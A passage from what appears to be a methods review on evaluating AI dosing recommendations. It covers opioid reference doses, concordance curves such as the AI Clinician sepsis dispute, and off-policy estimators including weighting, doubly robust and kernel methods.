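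Fixed steps add a further distortion. Andersen and colleagues use a 2 mg step for moderate pain, which usually means scores of 4 to 6. With a target score of 3, that step gives 2 mg per point above target at a score of 4 but only 0.67 mg per point at a score of 6. For our patient's slope, $kb$ would fall from 1 to 0.33 as his score rose from 4 to 6.

### When a comfortable patient could have had less

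The reference dose can be too high when a patient has no pain or side effects, because a rule that adjusts the dose for those outcomes leaves it unchanged. Pain can't fall below zero, so above some dose the pain score stops changing and every dose looks equally good. Suppose a woman wakes comfortable on 10 mg and would have been just as comfortable on 4 mg. The rule sets her reference dose at 10 mg, so the anaesthetist is scored as having made no error and a model that recommended 4 mg is scored as 6 mg off.

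Some operations seem to put most patients on the flat part of the dose-response curve. *Effect of opioid-free anesthesia combined with pectoral nerve block* reports a randomised trial in 133 patients having a breast removed. Median pain was 0 at one and four hours, with or without opioids in the anaesthetic. Eight of the 68 patients in the opioid group had adverse events after surgery, compared with none of the 65 in the opioid-free group. The rule might lower the dose for those eight. For the other 60 in that group, a pain-free recovery would confirm whatever dose they had received, although the trial suggests that most of them needed no opioid.

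The same pattern appears in routine records. In *Intraoperative fentanyl in endoscopic procedures and their impact on PACU time*, 93.0% of 3,744 patients who received fentanyl during an endoscopy reported no pain afterwards, as did 95.2% of 3,363 who received none. Clinicians chose who got fentanyl, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, but matching similar patients did not show a benefit either.

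A trial in women having gynaecological surgery, *Predicted Versus Non-Predicted Opioid Administration Using Preoperative Pain Sensitivity*, set one group's opioid dose by the pressure at which each woman began to feel pain. These women used less opioid over 48 hours than the control group, with no difference in pain scores or side effects. A rule based only on pain and side effects could not distinguish the two regimens, and would tend to accept the dose each woman received in both groups.

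The flat part therefore favours generous prescribers and counts against models that recommend less. A rule could lower the reference dose whenever the pain score is zero, but the size of the reduction would be a guess, because a score of zero doesn't show how much the dose exceeded what the patient needed.

### One pain score is a noisy reading

The term $k\varepsilon$ is the part of the rule's dose, in milligrams, that comes from error in the pain score. *A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention* models an observed score as a true score plus an error, and warns against choosing a treatment based on one reading. Extreme readings are the least reliable. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* explains that people who report unusually bad pain will, on average, report less the next time, even without treatment. Statisticians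 call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 300 patients all received their best dose and 100 of them happened to report moderate pain in the first hour. The rule adds 2 mg for those 100 and treats the doses they received as 2 mg too low. If it doesn't also lower the reference for unusually low pain scores, the average reference is 0.67 mg above the average best dose. A model trained to minimise squared error against these references would learn to overdose everyone slightly.

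Pain scores are noisy. *Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients*, a systematic review, cites low-quality evidence that a common pain scale has a test-retest reliability of 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.91. If the average score is 3, a patient who reports 7 has an expected true score of about 6.2, or about 5 if the reliability is at the lower end of the interval.

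Pain after a first knee replacement seems to have only weakly predicted pain after the second in *Analysis of Early Postoperative Pain in the First and Second Knee* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2015). The study followed 87 patients who had both knees replaced, at least three months apart, with the same technique and the same painkillers. On a scale from 0 to 100, average pain at rest after a day was 44.6 for the first knee and 52.8 for the second. The reported standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between a patient's two scores, so someone whose first knee hurt 20 points more than average could expect the second to hurt about 4 points more than average. The study is small, and its patients' scores were fairly similar, which lowers a correlation. Its statistics also need some caution, since it reports an F value of 333 where its own averages give about 3.6.

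Within a single recovery, need is much steadier. In *Two-period demand phenotypes of oliceridine-based patient-controlled intravenous analgesia after gynecologic surgery*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 325 women who gave themselves an opioid through a pump. Of the 81 in the top quarter for use on the first day, 61 were also in the top quarter on the second, compared with 20 of the other 244. Part of this reflects the type of surgery, because lasting high use was more likely after open operations and hysterectomies.

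These studies suggest that much of what looks like noise is a real difference in how much the patient needed on that day, with that wound. If so, a reference dose that rises with the pain score is correct for that day, but no anaesthetist or model could have known it beforehand. That makes it a poor standard for judging a dose chosen before the patient woke.

### How close could any model get?

Opioid needs are hard to predict. The best prediction model in *Decision support tools for adjusting perioperative opioid dosing* explained 31% of the variation in patients' needs, and the worst explained 10%. Their typical errors would be 83% and 95% as large, respectively, as the error from predicting the same average need for everyone. The review rated all the models at high risk of bias.

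Experienced anaesthetists also predict opioid needs poorly. In *Anaesthetist prediction of postoperative opioid use* (Taylor, De Bruyne and colleagues, 2023), specialists at eight Australian hospitals forecast, before the anaesthetic, how much opioid each patient would need in the recovery room. Across 487 patients, the correlation between the forecast and the actual dose was 0.21. The median forecast was 12 mg and the median actual dose was 4 mg, both in oral morphine equivalents, which are larger than the equivalent injected doses. The anaesthetists expected 82% of patients to need an opioid in the recovery room, and 52% did. Of the 89 patients they expected to need none, 23 received some.

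The forecasts may have been somewhat better than they look. An anaesthetist who expects severe pain will probably give more opioid during the operation, and the patient needs less afterwards. Taylor and colleagues compared the forecasts with opioid use in the recovery room and over the first 24 hours, but did not count what patients received during the operation. A correct forecast that the anaesthetist acted on could therefore look like an overestimate.

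Pain is no easier to predict. *Development and prospective validation of postoperative pain prediction from preoperative EHR data* tested a model on new patients. Its predictions of their worst pain on a 0 to 10 scale were typically off by 2.2 to 2.5 points, and predicted and actual scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.54.

Errors of this size make $k$ hard to choose. A small $k$ keeps the reference close to the clinician's dose. Setting $k = 1/b$ removes that pull but multiplies the noise by $1/b$. For our patient, $k$ would be 2 mg per point, so 2 points of noise would become 4 mg of error in the reference. Suppose clinicians are typically 2 mg from the best dose and a model is typically 1 mg from it. Measured against this noisy reference, their root-mean-square errors would be 4.5 and 4.1 mg. The model's true error is half the clinicians', but its measured error is only 8% lower, a difference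 that could easily go undetected with a few hundred patients.

### Rescue treatment changes the score

*Influence of aging on opioid dosing for perioperative pain management* describes a usual procedure in which the nurse gives small doses of morphine every five minutes until the pain subsides or side effects appear. Up to 98% of patients get relief this way, so their later pain scores are low whatever the anaesthetist gave.

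Suppose the nurse gives our patient 3 mg and his pain falls from 5 to 3.5. Keep the rule at 1 mg per point, with a target of 3, and assume that a milligram in the recovery room does as much as a milligram in the operating theatre. The same recovery then supports four different reference doses:

| What the rule uses | Reference dose |
|---|---|
| Pain on arrival | 8 mg |
| Pain after rescue, ignoring the rescue dose | 6.5 mg |
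| Pain after rescue, counting the rescue dose as part of the dose given | 9.5 mg |
| Pain on arrival, plus the whole rescue dose | 11 mg |

If the reference dose ignores the rescue dose, the anaesthetist's dose is 0.5 mg from the reference and the perfect model's is 3.5 mg away. If the reference includes both the rescue dose and a correction for the pain that dose relieved, it counts the same need twice. Staff in the OPIAID cohort will record pain before every opioid dose, so the cohort's rules can separate the rescue dose from the pain correction.

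Counting the rescue dose as part of the dose works best because it can make an error in $k$ matter less. If the nurse gave $g$, the equation becomes $r = (1-kb)(d+g) + kb\,d^* + k\varepsilon$. This pulls $r$ towards the total the patient received, so the closer the nurse brought that total to the best dose, the less an error in $k$ matters.

### The target is a value judgement

The best dose depends on how much pain is acceptable. If our patient's target were 2 instead of 3, his best dose would be 12 mg, because another point of pain relief takes 2 mg more at his slope. That 2 mg increase is as large as the whole correction.

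Replacing the target with an explicit trade-off between pain and harm makes the judgement visible, but the answer stays just as sensitive to it. Suppose pain falls by $b$ points per milligram while the severity of side effects grows with the square of the dose, $S = c\,d^2/2$. With weights $w_{pain}$ and $w_{side}$, the best dose is

$$d^* = \frac{w_{pain}}{w_{side}} \cdot \frac{b}{c}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.05$, equal weights give a best dose of 10 mg. Halving the weight on side effects raises it to 20 mg, and doubling that weight lowers it to 5 mg. If side effects also rose linearly with dose, the best dose would be either no morphine or the most the rule allows.

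The trade-off also differs between drugs that researchers put on one scale. *Association of Intraoperative Opioid Administration With Postoperative Pain and Opioid Use* reports that higher fentanyl doses were associated with shorter hospital stays and no increase in adverse effects, while higher hydromorphone doses were associated with longer stays, slowed breathing and nausea. Andersen and colleagues accept that a single optimal outcome may not exist. On the day after surgery, they will ask patients who had pain or side effects to rate from 0 to 10 how much each one disturbed their recovery. Researchers could use those ratings to weight the outcomes, although a patient who stopped breathing and was revived may not remember it as a problem.

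### When the same rules supply the doses and the reference

In OPIAID, the same rules may have produced both the reference doses and the doses being tested. Suppose that men like our patient typically get 6 mg but need 10, and that the rule has $kb = 0.5$, so their reference doses average 8 mg. A model trained on those references learns to recommend 8 mg. If the references in the new cohort also average 8 mg, the model gets a nearly perfect score, while a model that recommended the 10 mg these men need would be scored as 2 mg off.

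Testing on new patients or at a new hospital protects against a model that has memorised its training data, but it does not correct mistakes in the rule that sets the reference dose, because the same rule is applied there. The remedy is a reference that doesn't depend on the rule, such as doses chosen by specialists who haven't seen it, or the total dose at which patients became comfortable. A simple test is to score a deliberately crude baseline, such as the average administered dose for the operation plus the average correction. If the baseline does almost as well as the model, the score mostly measures how well a model imitates the rule.

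### When the reference can be trusted, and how to check

The approach can still work where the slope is known, because $kb$ is then close to 1. The insulin calculators described in *ESCADA (2021)* divide the distance from the blood sugar target by the patient's correction factor, which is $b$, so $k = 1/b$. But the factor has to be right, and *ESCADA* notes that tuning it for each patient can be difficult. If a pump is set to 95 mg/dL per unit and the true figure is 60, $kb$ is 0.63 and the correction closes only about 63% of the gap.

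Repeated measurements also help, because averaging four independent scores halves the noise and lets a rule use a larger $k$ without amplifying random variation. Chen and colleagues found that use was steady from one day to the next, which suggests that a reference based on a whole recovery would be more reliable than one based on the first hour, at least for that recovery.

Researchers can also measure the pull towards the clinician in their own data by plotting the reference dose against the administered dose among similar patients. The three identical men received 6, 10 and 14 mg and had reference doses of 8, 10 and 12 mg, which gives a slope of one half, or $1-kb$. A flat line means that the reference doesn't depend on who gave the anaesthetic. A steep line means that the reference largely follows the administered dose, or that anaesthetists recognised needs that aren't in the records.

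Researchers can also check the rule on patients whom a nurse treated until they were comfortable, by calculating a reference from the arrival score alone and comparing it with the total dose each patient eventually received. If the rule consistently gives half of the extra dose that patients needed, its step is too small. Researchers can also easily rerun the whole comparison with half and double the step, and with the target a point higher and lower, to see whether the winner depends on those choices. For our patient it depends on the step, since the perfect model loses at $k = 0.5$ mg per point, ties at 1 and wins at 2.

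*Response heterogeneity* argues that separating a patient's lasting individual need from chance requires observing the same patient on the same treatment more than once. It points out that trials that do this are rare because they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical. Some treatments, such as gallbladder removal, can't be repeated at all. But people take insulin, warfarin and some other drugs for years, which allows repeated observations without a special trial.

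## Does it help to compare patients who happened to receive the recommended dose?

In a concordance analysis, researchers run the model on past records, find the patients who happened to receive close to the recommended dose, and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. If the model recommends 10 mg of morphine for men having their gallbladders removed, the men who got about 10 mg form the concordant group. Our patient, who got 6 mg and woke in pain, is in the discordant group. The method is appealing because it needs no reference dose and every outcome in the comparison was observed.

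For continuous doses, researchers usually plot an outcome such as mortality against the gap between the administered and recommended doses. The curve is typically U-shaped, with the fewest deaths at a gap of zero. GLUCOSE's agreement curve for insulin was similar but used time in the target range instead of deaths. Such a curve does not by itself show that patients did worse because their clinicians strayed from the model's dose.

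### The AI Clinician

The best-known curve of this kind comes from research on sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Intensive care doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors differ widely in how much of each they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents a reinforcement learning program that recommends one of five dose levels of each treatment every four hours. The researchers developed it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

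For each patient, the team averaged the gap between the administered and recommended doses over up to three days, then plotted mortality against that average. They reported that, for both fluids and vasopressors, mortality was lowest where the gap was smallest and rose as patients received more or less than recommended. They also estimated the value of the program's rule by reweighting the records, and called for prospective trials.

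Some readers took the curve as proof of benefit. Angehrn, Haldna and colleagues (2020) wrote in the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* that mortality was significantly lower "when prescribers followed the AI Clinician's suggestions". The program didn't exist when these patients were treated, so no prescriber could have followed its suggestions. Some clinicians had chosen similar doses for their own reasons.

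### A dose that makes no difference

Clinicians' reasons for choosing a dose can produce the whole difference in outcomes between doses, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 patients have the same disease, half of them mildly and half severely. Clinicians tend to give the low dose to mild patients and the high dose to severe ones. The dose has no effect. Whichever dose they receive, 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients do well.

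| Patients | Dose received | Number | Did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Low | 80 | 72 |
| Mild | High | 20 | 18 |
| Severe | Low | 20 | 10 |
| Severe | High | 80 | 40 |

A model recommends the low dose to all 200 patients. Of the 100 who received it, the concordant group, 82 did well, compared with 58 of the 100 who received the high dose. Concordant patients did better by 24 percentage points because 80 of them had mild disease, compared with 20 of the others. If everyone had received the low dose, as the model recommends, 70% would have done well, the same as under current practice.

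The bias depends on the rule under test. Here are three rules applied to the same 200 patients, all with the same true value:

| Rule | Concordant patients who did well | Discordant patients who did well | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose for everyone | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| High dose for everyone | 58% | 82% | 70% |
| Low for mild, high for severe | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The comparison can also favour a harmful rule. Suppose the low dose is useless in severe disease, so that all 20 severe patients who received it did badly. In the concordant group, 72% of patients still did well, compared with 58% of the others. But giving everyone the low dose would cut the share of all patients who do well from 65% to 45%.

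### Why bigger gaps tend to mean sicker patients

A curve of survival against the gap between the clinician's dose and the model's has the same problem as a comparison of two groups. For a drug like a vasopressor, the reason is partly arithmetic. Doses can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed the larger dose. If the two doses differ by 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, one of them must be at least 0.5, which is a dose for someone in severe shock. Patients who need no vasopressor, and for whom the model recommends none, all have a gap of zero. So the sickest patients tend to be at the two ends of the curve and the healthiest in the middle, even if neither dose affects survival.

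In the hospitals used to test the AI Clinician, patients received no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the program would have given none 70% of the time. The two must therefore have agreed on no vasopressor at least 53% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues counted a close match on vasopressor dose 58% of the time, so at least nine in ten of those matches were periods when the patient received none and the program recommended none.

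Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, warned about such curves a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* calls the approach the U-curve method. The group trained their own sepsis program on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database and got the expected U, with the lowest mortality where the recommended and given doses agreed. Then they drew the curves for two rules that no doctor would accept, one that never treats anybody and one that picks doses at random. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

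For the rule that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received, so the curve shows only that sicker patients get more of the drug and die more often. Gottesman and colleagues say the other curves look similar because of how they grouped doses. Most doses in the records are small and a few are very large. The program chose between no drug and four dose levels, each covering a quarter of the doses clinicians gave, so all but the top level were close to zero on the scale of the graph. For most patients, the program's recommendation was therefore nearly the same as no drug.

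The AI Clinician grouped doses in the same way. Its three lowest vasopressor levels all lie below 0.22, on a graph that runs to 1. For a patient who received 0.8, recommending any of those levels gives a gap of about 0.6 to 0.8. A much worse program would therefore probably have produced much the same curve. This does not prove that the AI Clinician's curve is entirely an artefact, since Gottesman and colleagues tested a different program. Drawing the no-drug and random curves beside the AI Clinician's would have been an easy check.

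### The dispute over the curves

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that nobody could judge the AI Clinician from the curves alone, because the curves don't account for other illnesses or for whether patients got antibiotics in time. A patient who received 800 mL more fluid than the program recommended may have been sicker to begin with.

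They also compared the curves from the two databases. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended. In the test hospitals, they concluded that the same shortfall made no difference to mortality. If receiving close to the recommended dose saved lives, the effect should have been similar in both.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the Boston test set was much smaller, with 3,417 patients against 80,257, so its curves were noisier. They also said that doctors don't know whether giving less fluid is harmful in sepsis, and cited a trial whose results leaned towards restriction. The point about fluid is fair, but it weakens the case for the curve. If patients do equally well on 1.2 litres less than the program recommends,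 matching its fluid dose can't be what keeps them alive.

In the reply, the team also disclosed a flaw that the critics had missed. They had averaged the gaps for each patient, so someone who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. GLUCOSE's daily insulin totals have the same weakness. The team redrew the curves with the gaps added up regardless of direction and got a different result. This method stops the gaps from cancelling out, but it introduces another link to severity, because a patient who needs large doses for three days has more chances to build up a gap than one who needs them for a few hours.

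The two sides also argued about an odd result in the original paper's reweighted estimates. For most of the 500 versions of the program, a rule of giving no drugs scored better than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for this rule used only patients who had received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest. This is the same problem as in the 200-patient example, but in real data. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since it recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them. That rules out the simplest version of the problem, in which the program scores well by recommending no drugs. But patients whose treatment matches a rule that recommends more drugs can still be healthier than those whose treatment doesn't, as the vasopressor matches suggest.

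Komorowski and colleagues described their program as a proof of concept that was far from ready for use on patients, and their critics agreed.

### Recent use and recent criticism

Researchers have kept using the method. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower when clinicians' doses were close to those its program recommended. The program chose from a continuous range of doses, which avoids the coarse dose levels that Gottesman and colleagues criticised. But a continuous range doesn't stop sicker patients from getting larger doses, and so larger gaps between the two doses.

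*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (Li, Liu and Kang, 2026) uses concordance to evaluate a program that chooses between reduced, standard and intensified herbal treatment at each visit for patients with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Patients were in remission at the next visit in 70.0% of the 1,165 cases where the clinician's choice matched the program's, and in 59.6% of the 2,903 where it did not. Li, Liu and Kang suggest a difference of this size could be the target for a future trial.

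The clinicians matched the program at 29% of visits, slightly less often than if they had picked one of the three options at random. The program recommended intensified treatment at roughly seven visits in ten, so the comparison is largely between visits with and without intensified treatment. It gives little evidence about whether the program chose the right patients to intensify. A fixed rule of intensifying treatment for everyone had a higher estimated reward than the program, 0.864 against 0.552, before accounting for the burden of treatment.

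Differences in severity may well have biased this comparison against the program. Li and colleagues note that clinicians intensified treatment more often in sicker patients, which would make the concordant group sicker, as with the high-dose rule in the invented example. Other differences could have favoured the program. They acknowledge that concordance may simply be a sign that patients were better managed in other ways, and they found that the strongest predictor of relapse was how reliably patients took their medicine. With possible biases in both directions, the 10-point gap could overstate or understate the program's effect.

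In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) developed a sepsis program on 25,370 intensive care stays and used regression to relate patients' outcomes to the distance between the clinicians' doses and the program's. Patients whose doses were closer to the program's had more days without organ support and recovered from shock faster. This is better evidence than a raw curve because the regression adjusts for differences between patients, but it can only adjust for differences that are in the records.

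In *Language-informed treatment recommendations in psychiatry*, Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies of treatment recommendation systems still compare patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with those whose treatment didn't. They argue that this does not give an unbiased estimate of the benefit, because of confounding by indication and because patients' preferences and the availability of services also influence treatment. The review *Precision medicine in sepsis* makes the same objection to the AI Clinician's result and calls for randomised comparisons before anyone relies on a program's treatment recommendations.

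### What the comparison is good for

Concordance is still useful as a plausibility check. If patients who received the recommended dose did much worse than the rest, the developers should find out why before going any further. The cause may be harmless, as in the invented example, where the high-dose rule looked 24 points worse than its alternative but did no damage. It may also be a unit error or a model that recommends too much for frail patients. The model's curve should be plotted with curves for no drug, random doses and one fixed dose for everybody. If it looks like those curves, it is no evidence in the model's favour.

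The disagreements are also a good source of cases for clinicians to review. Gottesman and colleagues found that programs trained on the sepsis data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the programs favoured an option clinicians had hardly ever tried. A U-shaped curve would not reveal this, but an intensive care doctor who read a few of the records with the largest gaps would probably notice it quickly. The records of patients who received the recommended dose and did badly are also worth reading, because a summary curve hides them.

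Finally, comparing the two groups is a starting point for adjustment. Shui and colleagues recommend reporting how the groups differed before treatment and how far they overlap, then using matching, weighting or a method that also models the outcome. In the invented example, splitting the patients by severity is enough to remove the 24-point advantage. Whether or not they received the recommended dose, 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients did well.

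Adjusting for severity works in this example because the records list every patient's severity correctly. Suppose instead that they put one patient in five in the wrong severity group, regardless of dose. Among patients recorded as mild, 88% of those on the recommended dose would do well, compared with 70% of the rest. Among those recorded as severe, the figures would be 70% and 52%. Even after adjustment, a recommended dose with no effect would seem to raise the share of patients who do well by about 18 percentage points.

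## How can the value of a dosing rule be estimated from the doses that were given?

Splitting the 200 invented patients by severity removed the recommended dose's false advantage. Real records list dozens of characteristics, too many to split patients by all at once. Off-policy evaluation instead uses statistical models to make the same adjustment, estimating a dosing rule's value from records in which clinicians chose the doses. A researcher can model how outcomes depend on the dose, how clinicians chose it, or both. All three approaches rely on consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap.

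### Predicting the outcome at the recommended dose

The most direct method is to fit an outcome model, $\hat\mu(d, x)$, which predicts the outcome of a patient with characteristics $x$ at dose $d$. The researcher then enters the recommended dose for each of the $n$ patients and averages the predictions:

$$\hat V_{OM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\mu(\pi(X_i), X_i).$$

For the 200 patients, the outcome model can be a table of success rates. On the low dose, 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients did well. The rule gives everyone the low dose, and half the patients are mild, so the estimated value is 70%. This matches the true value, whereas the concordance comparison gave 82%.

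With more characteristics and a continuous dose, a table no longer works, and the researcher has to choose a shape for the dose-response curve. Suppose a patient's recovery score is 4 at 4 mg of morphine, rises steadily to 7 at 10 mg and then drops to 5 at 14 mg. If nearly all patients received between 4 and 9 mg, a straight line fits the data almost perfectly but predicts a score of 9 at 14 mg. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital won't reveal the mistake, because hardly any of them received more than 9 mg.

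### Reweighting the patients who received the recommended dose

Inverse probability weighting does not need an outcome model. It uses only patients who received the recommended dose, and it gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. If one in five severe patients received the low dose, each of them has to represent five severe patients, so each gets a weight of 5. In general,

$$\hat V_{IPW} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{D_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{p(D_i \mid X_i)}\,Y_i,$$

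where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the patient received the recommended dose and 0 otherwise, and $p(D_i \mid X_i)$ is the probability that a patient with those characteristics receives that dose. For the invented patients, the calculation is as follows:

| Patients on the low dose | Number | Chance of the low dose | Weight | Did well | Did well, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 80% | 1.25 | 72 | 90 |
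| Severe | 20 | 20% | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The weighted total is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The method also detects the harmful rule from the same example, in which the low dose was useless in severe disease. For that rule, the 50 in the last row becomes 0, and the estimate drops to 45%, which is its true value.

Weighting has a cost in precision. The 20 severe patients on the low dose carry half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on how those few people fared. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information:

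$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. The weights add up to 200, and their squares add up to $80 \times 1.25^2 + 20 \times 5^2 = 625$. The 100 concordant patients therefore have an effective sample size of $40{,}000/625 = 64$.

The weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. If the researcher had ignored severity, she would have estimated a 50% chance of the low dose for everyone and given everyone a weight of 2. The effective sample size would have been 100, and the estimate 82%, the same wrong answer as before.

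Small probabilities are the main weakness of the method. A patient who had a 1% chance of the recommended dose should get a weight of 100, but if the model of clinicians' choices underestimates that chance as 0.5%, the weight doubles to 200. Weighting also can't correct errors in the records. If the records put one patient in five in the wrong severity group, the weighted estimate is 79%, which removes only about a quarter of the original 12-point error. The outcome model also gives 79%, because it uses the same records.

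### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimate starts from the outcome model's predictions and then corrects them, using the errors the model made on patients who did receive the recommended dose:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(\pi(X_i), X_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{D_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{p(D_i \mid X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(D_i, X_i)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts that 82% of all patients will do well on the low dose. Among the 80 mild patients who received it, 72 did well, about 6 more than predicted. Among the 20 severe patients, 10 did well, about 6 fewer than predicted. These errors cancel out without weights, but weighting the mild patients by 1.25 and the severe patients by 5 changes them to +8 and −32, a total of −24 across 200 patients. This lowers the estimate from 82% to the correct 70%.

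The correction also does no harm if the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, because then there are no systematic errors to multiply. These are the results for the 200 patients when one or both models ignore severity:

| Which model ignores severity | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome model | 82% | 70% | 70% |
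| Dose model | 70% | 82% | 70% |
| Both | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In practice both models will be somewhat wrong. *Non-greedy Tree-based Learning for Estimating Global Optimal Dynamic Treatment Decision Rules* (Wang and Wang, 2023) proves for continuous doses that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each is off by about a tenth, the product is about a hundredth. This is a strong reason to prefer the combination. However, both models use the same recorded characteristics, so if the anaesthetist gave a lower dose because of something she never wrote down, both are wrong for the same reason, and the last row of the table applies.

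### When the dose is a continuous number

For a truly continuous dose, the probability of an exact match is zero. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, replaced the exact match with a kernel, a function that gives full credit to doses equal to the recommended one and less to doses further away:

$$\hat V_K = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{\pi(X_i) - D_i}{h}\right)\frac{Y_i}{f(D_i \mid X_i)}.$$

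The bandwidth $h$ sets how close a patient's dose has to be to the recommended dose to count. The density $f(D_i \mid X_i)$ replaces the probability and measures, per milligram, how common the patient's dose is among similar patients.

The simplest kernel counts every dose within $h$ of the recommended one equally. Suppose $h$ is 1 mg and the model recommends 10 mg for men like our patient, so doses from 9 to 11 mg count. If the density of doses in that range is 0.05 per milligram, about one in ten of these men received such a dose, and each man who did gets a weight of 10. Our patient received 6 mg, so his weight is zero. In the doubly robust version, which Kallus and Zhou also give, he contributes his predicted outcome at 10 mg.

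A wider bandwidth reduces noise but adds bias. Suppose the recovery score is highest at the recommended dose and falls along a smooth curve to a full point lower 3 mg to either side. A window of 3 mg each way then understates the rule's value by a third of a point, because it includes patients who received worse doses. A window of 1 mg each way understates it by only about 0.04 points, but uses a third as many patients. Smoothing therefore tends to understate the value of a rule that recommends the best dose for each patient. Kallus and Zhou show that this bias grows with the square of the bandwidth, and that the best bandwidth shrinks slowly as the data grow, so halving it takes 32 times as many patients.

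Many patients are lost even in good conditions. If the 656 patients in the planned OPIAID cohort had doses spread evenly between 4 and 14 mg, regardless of their characteristics, only about 131 would have a dose within 1 mg of the recommended one.

If a rule recommends 0.5 mg and the window extends 1 mg each way, a quarter of the window covers negative doses, which no patient can receive, so the estimate is a quarter too low. Kallus and Zhou correct for this by rescaling the kernel. They also suggest dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $nh$, which makes the estimate more stable. If the outcome is a harm and the researcher searches for the rule with the lowest estimated harm, the search can favor a rule that recommends doses nobody received, because such a rule gives every patient a weight of zero and so has an estimated harm of zero. Kallus and Zhou add a penalty for noisy estimates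 to discourage such rules.

Kallus and Zhou tested the kernel method on records of warfarin patients whose eventual stable doses were known. For each patient they simulated an initial dose that depended partly on body mass index, and measured harm as the distance from the stable dose beyond a 10% margin. The dosing rule chosen with the kernel method had an average harm of 10.2, compared with 11.0 for the rule from an outcome model, 11.7 for giving everyone the average dose, and 8.9 for the best possible rule of the same kind. The kernel method therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over the average dose. The conditions were favourable, since Kallus and Zhou had set the doses themselves and knew the densities exactly, whereas a researcher using real records has to estimate them. Ai, Fang and Xie (2024), in *Data-Driven Policy Learning for Continuous Treatments*, developed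 a version that estimates the densities with machine learning and adjusts for the effect of doing so.

Sorting doses into a few levels avoids using densities, but Kallus and Zhou found in simulations that ten equal dose levels gave systematically biased estimates. With the warfarin data, most of the probabilities for each level were close to 0 or 1, which made the weights nearly useless.

### When patients receive many doses

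Insulin after heart surgery, vasopressors in sepsis and most long-term drugs are given as a series of doses, each depending on how the patient responded to the last. The value of a rule is then the average total outcome if every dose followed the rule.

Importance sampling extends weighting to this case. At each step $t$, the researcher divides the probability that the rule would give the recorded dose by the probability that the clinician would, and then multiplies these ratios over the patient's whole course:

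$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\pi(d_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(d_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's state at step $t$, such as blood sugar and recent doses, $L$ is the number of steps, and $\pi_b$ is clinicians' usual behaviour. Weighted importance sampling multiplies each patient's outcome by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the total weight. Dividing by the total weight introduces a little bias but makes the estimate much steadier.

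If the rule always recommends exactly one dose at a time, a patient gets a weight of zero if the clinician gives a different dose even once. Even if clinicians agreed with the rule 90% of the time, independently from hour to hour, only 8% of patients would have doses that matched the rule for a full day. Researchers often soften the rule, for example by letting it choose another dose 1% of the time, so that patients with a few mismatches keep a small weight, but they are then evaluating a slightly different rule.

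### Four models of the same prescribing

Weights are only as good as the model of how clinicians chose the doses, and research on darbepoetin shows how much that model can matter. Darbepoetin raises haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, in people with kidney failure. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) used records from ten UK kidney centres between 2004 and 2016 to compare deaths within eight months under dose-adjustment rules that aimed for different haemoglobin ranges.

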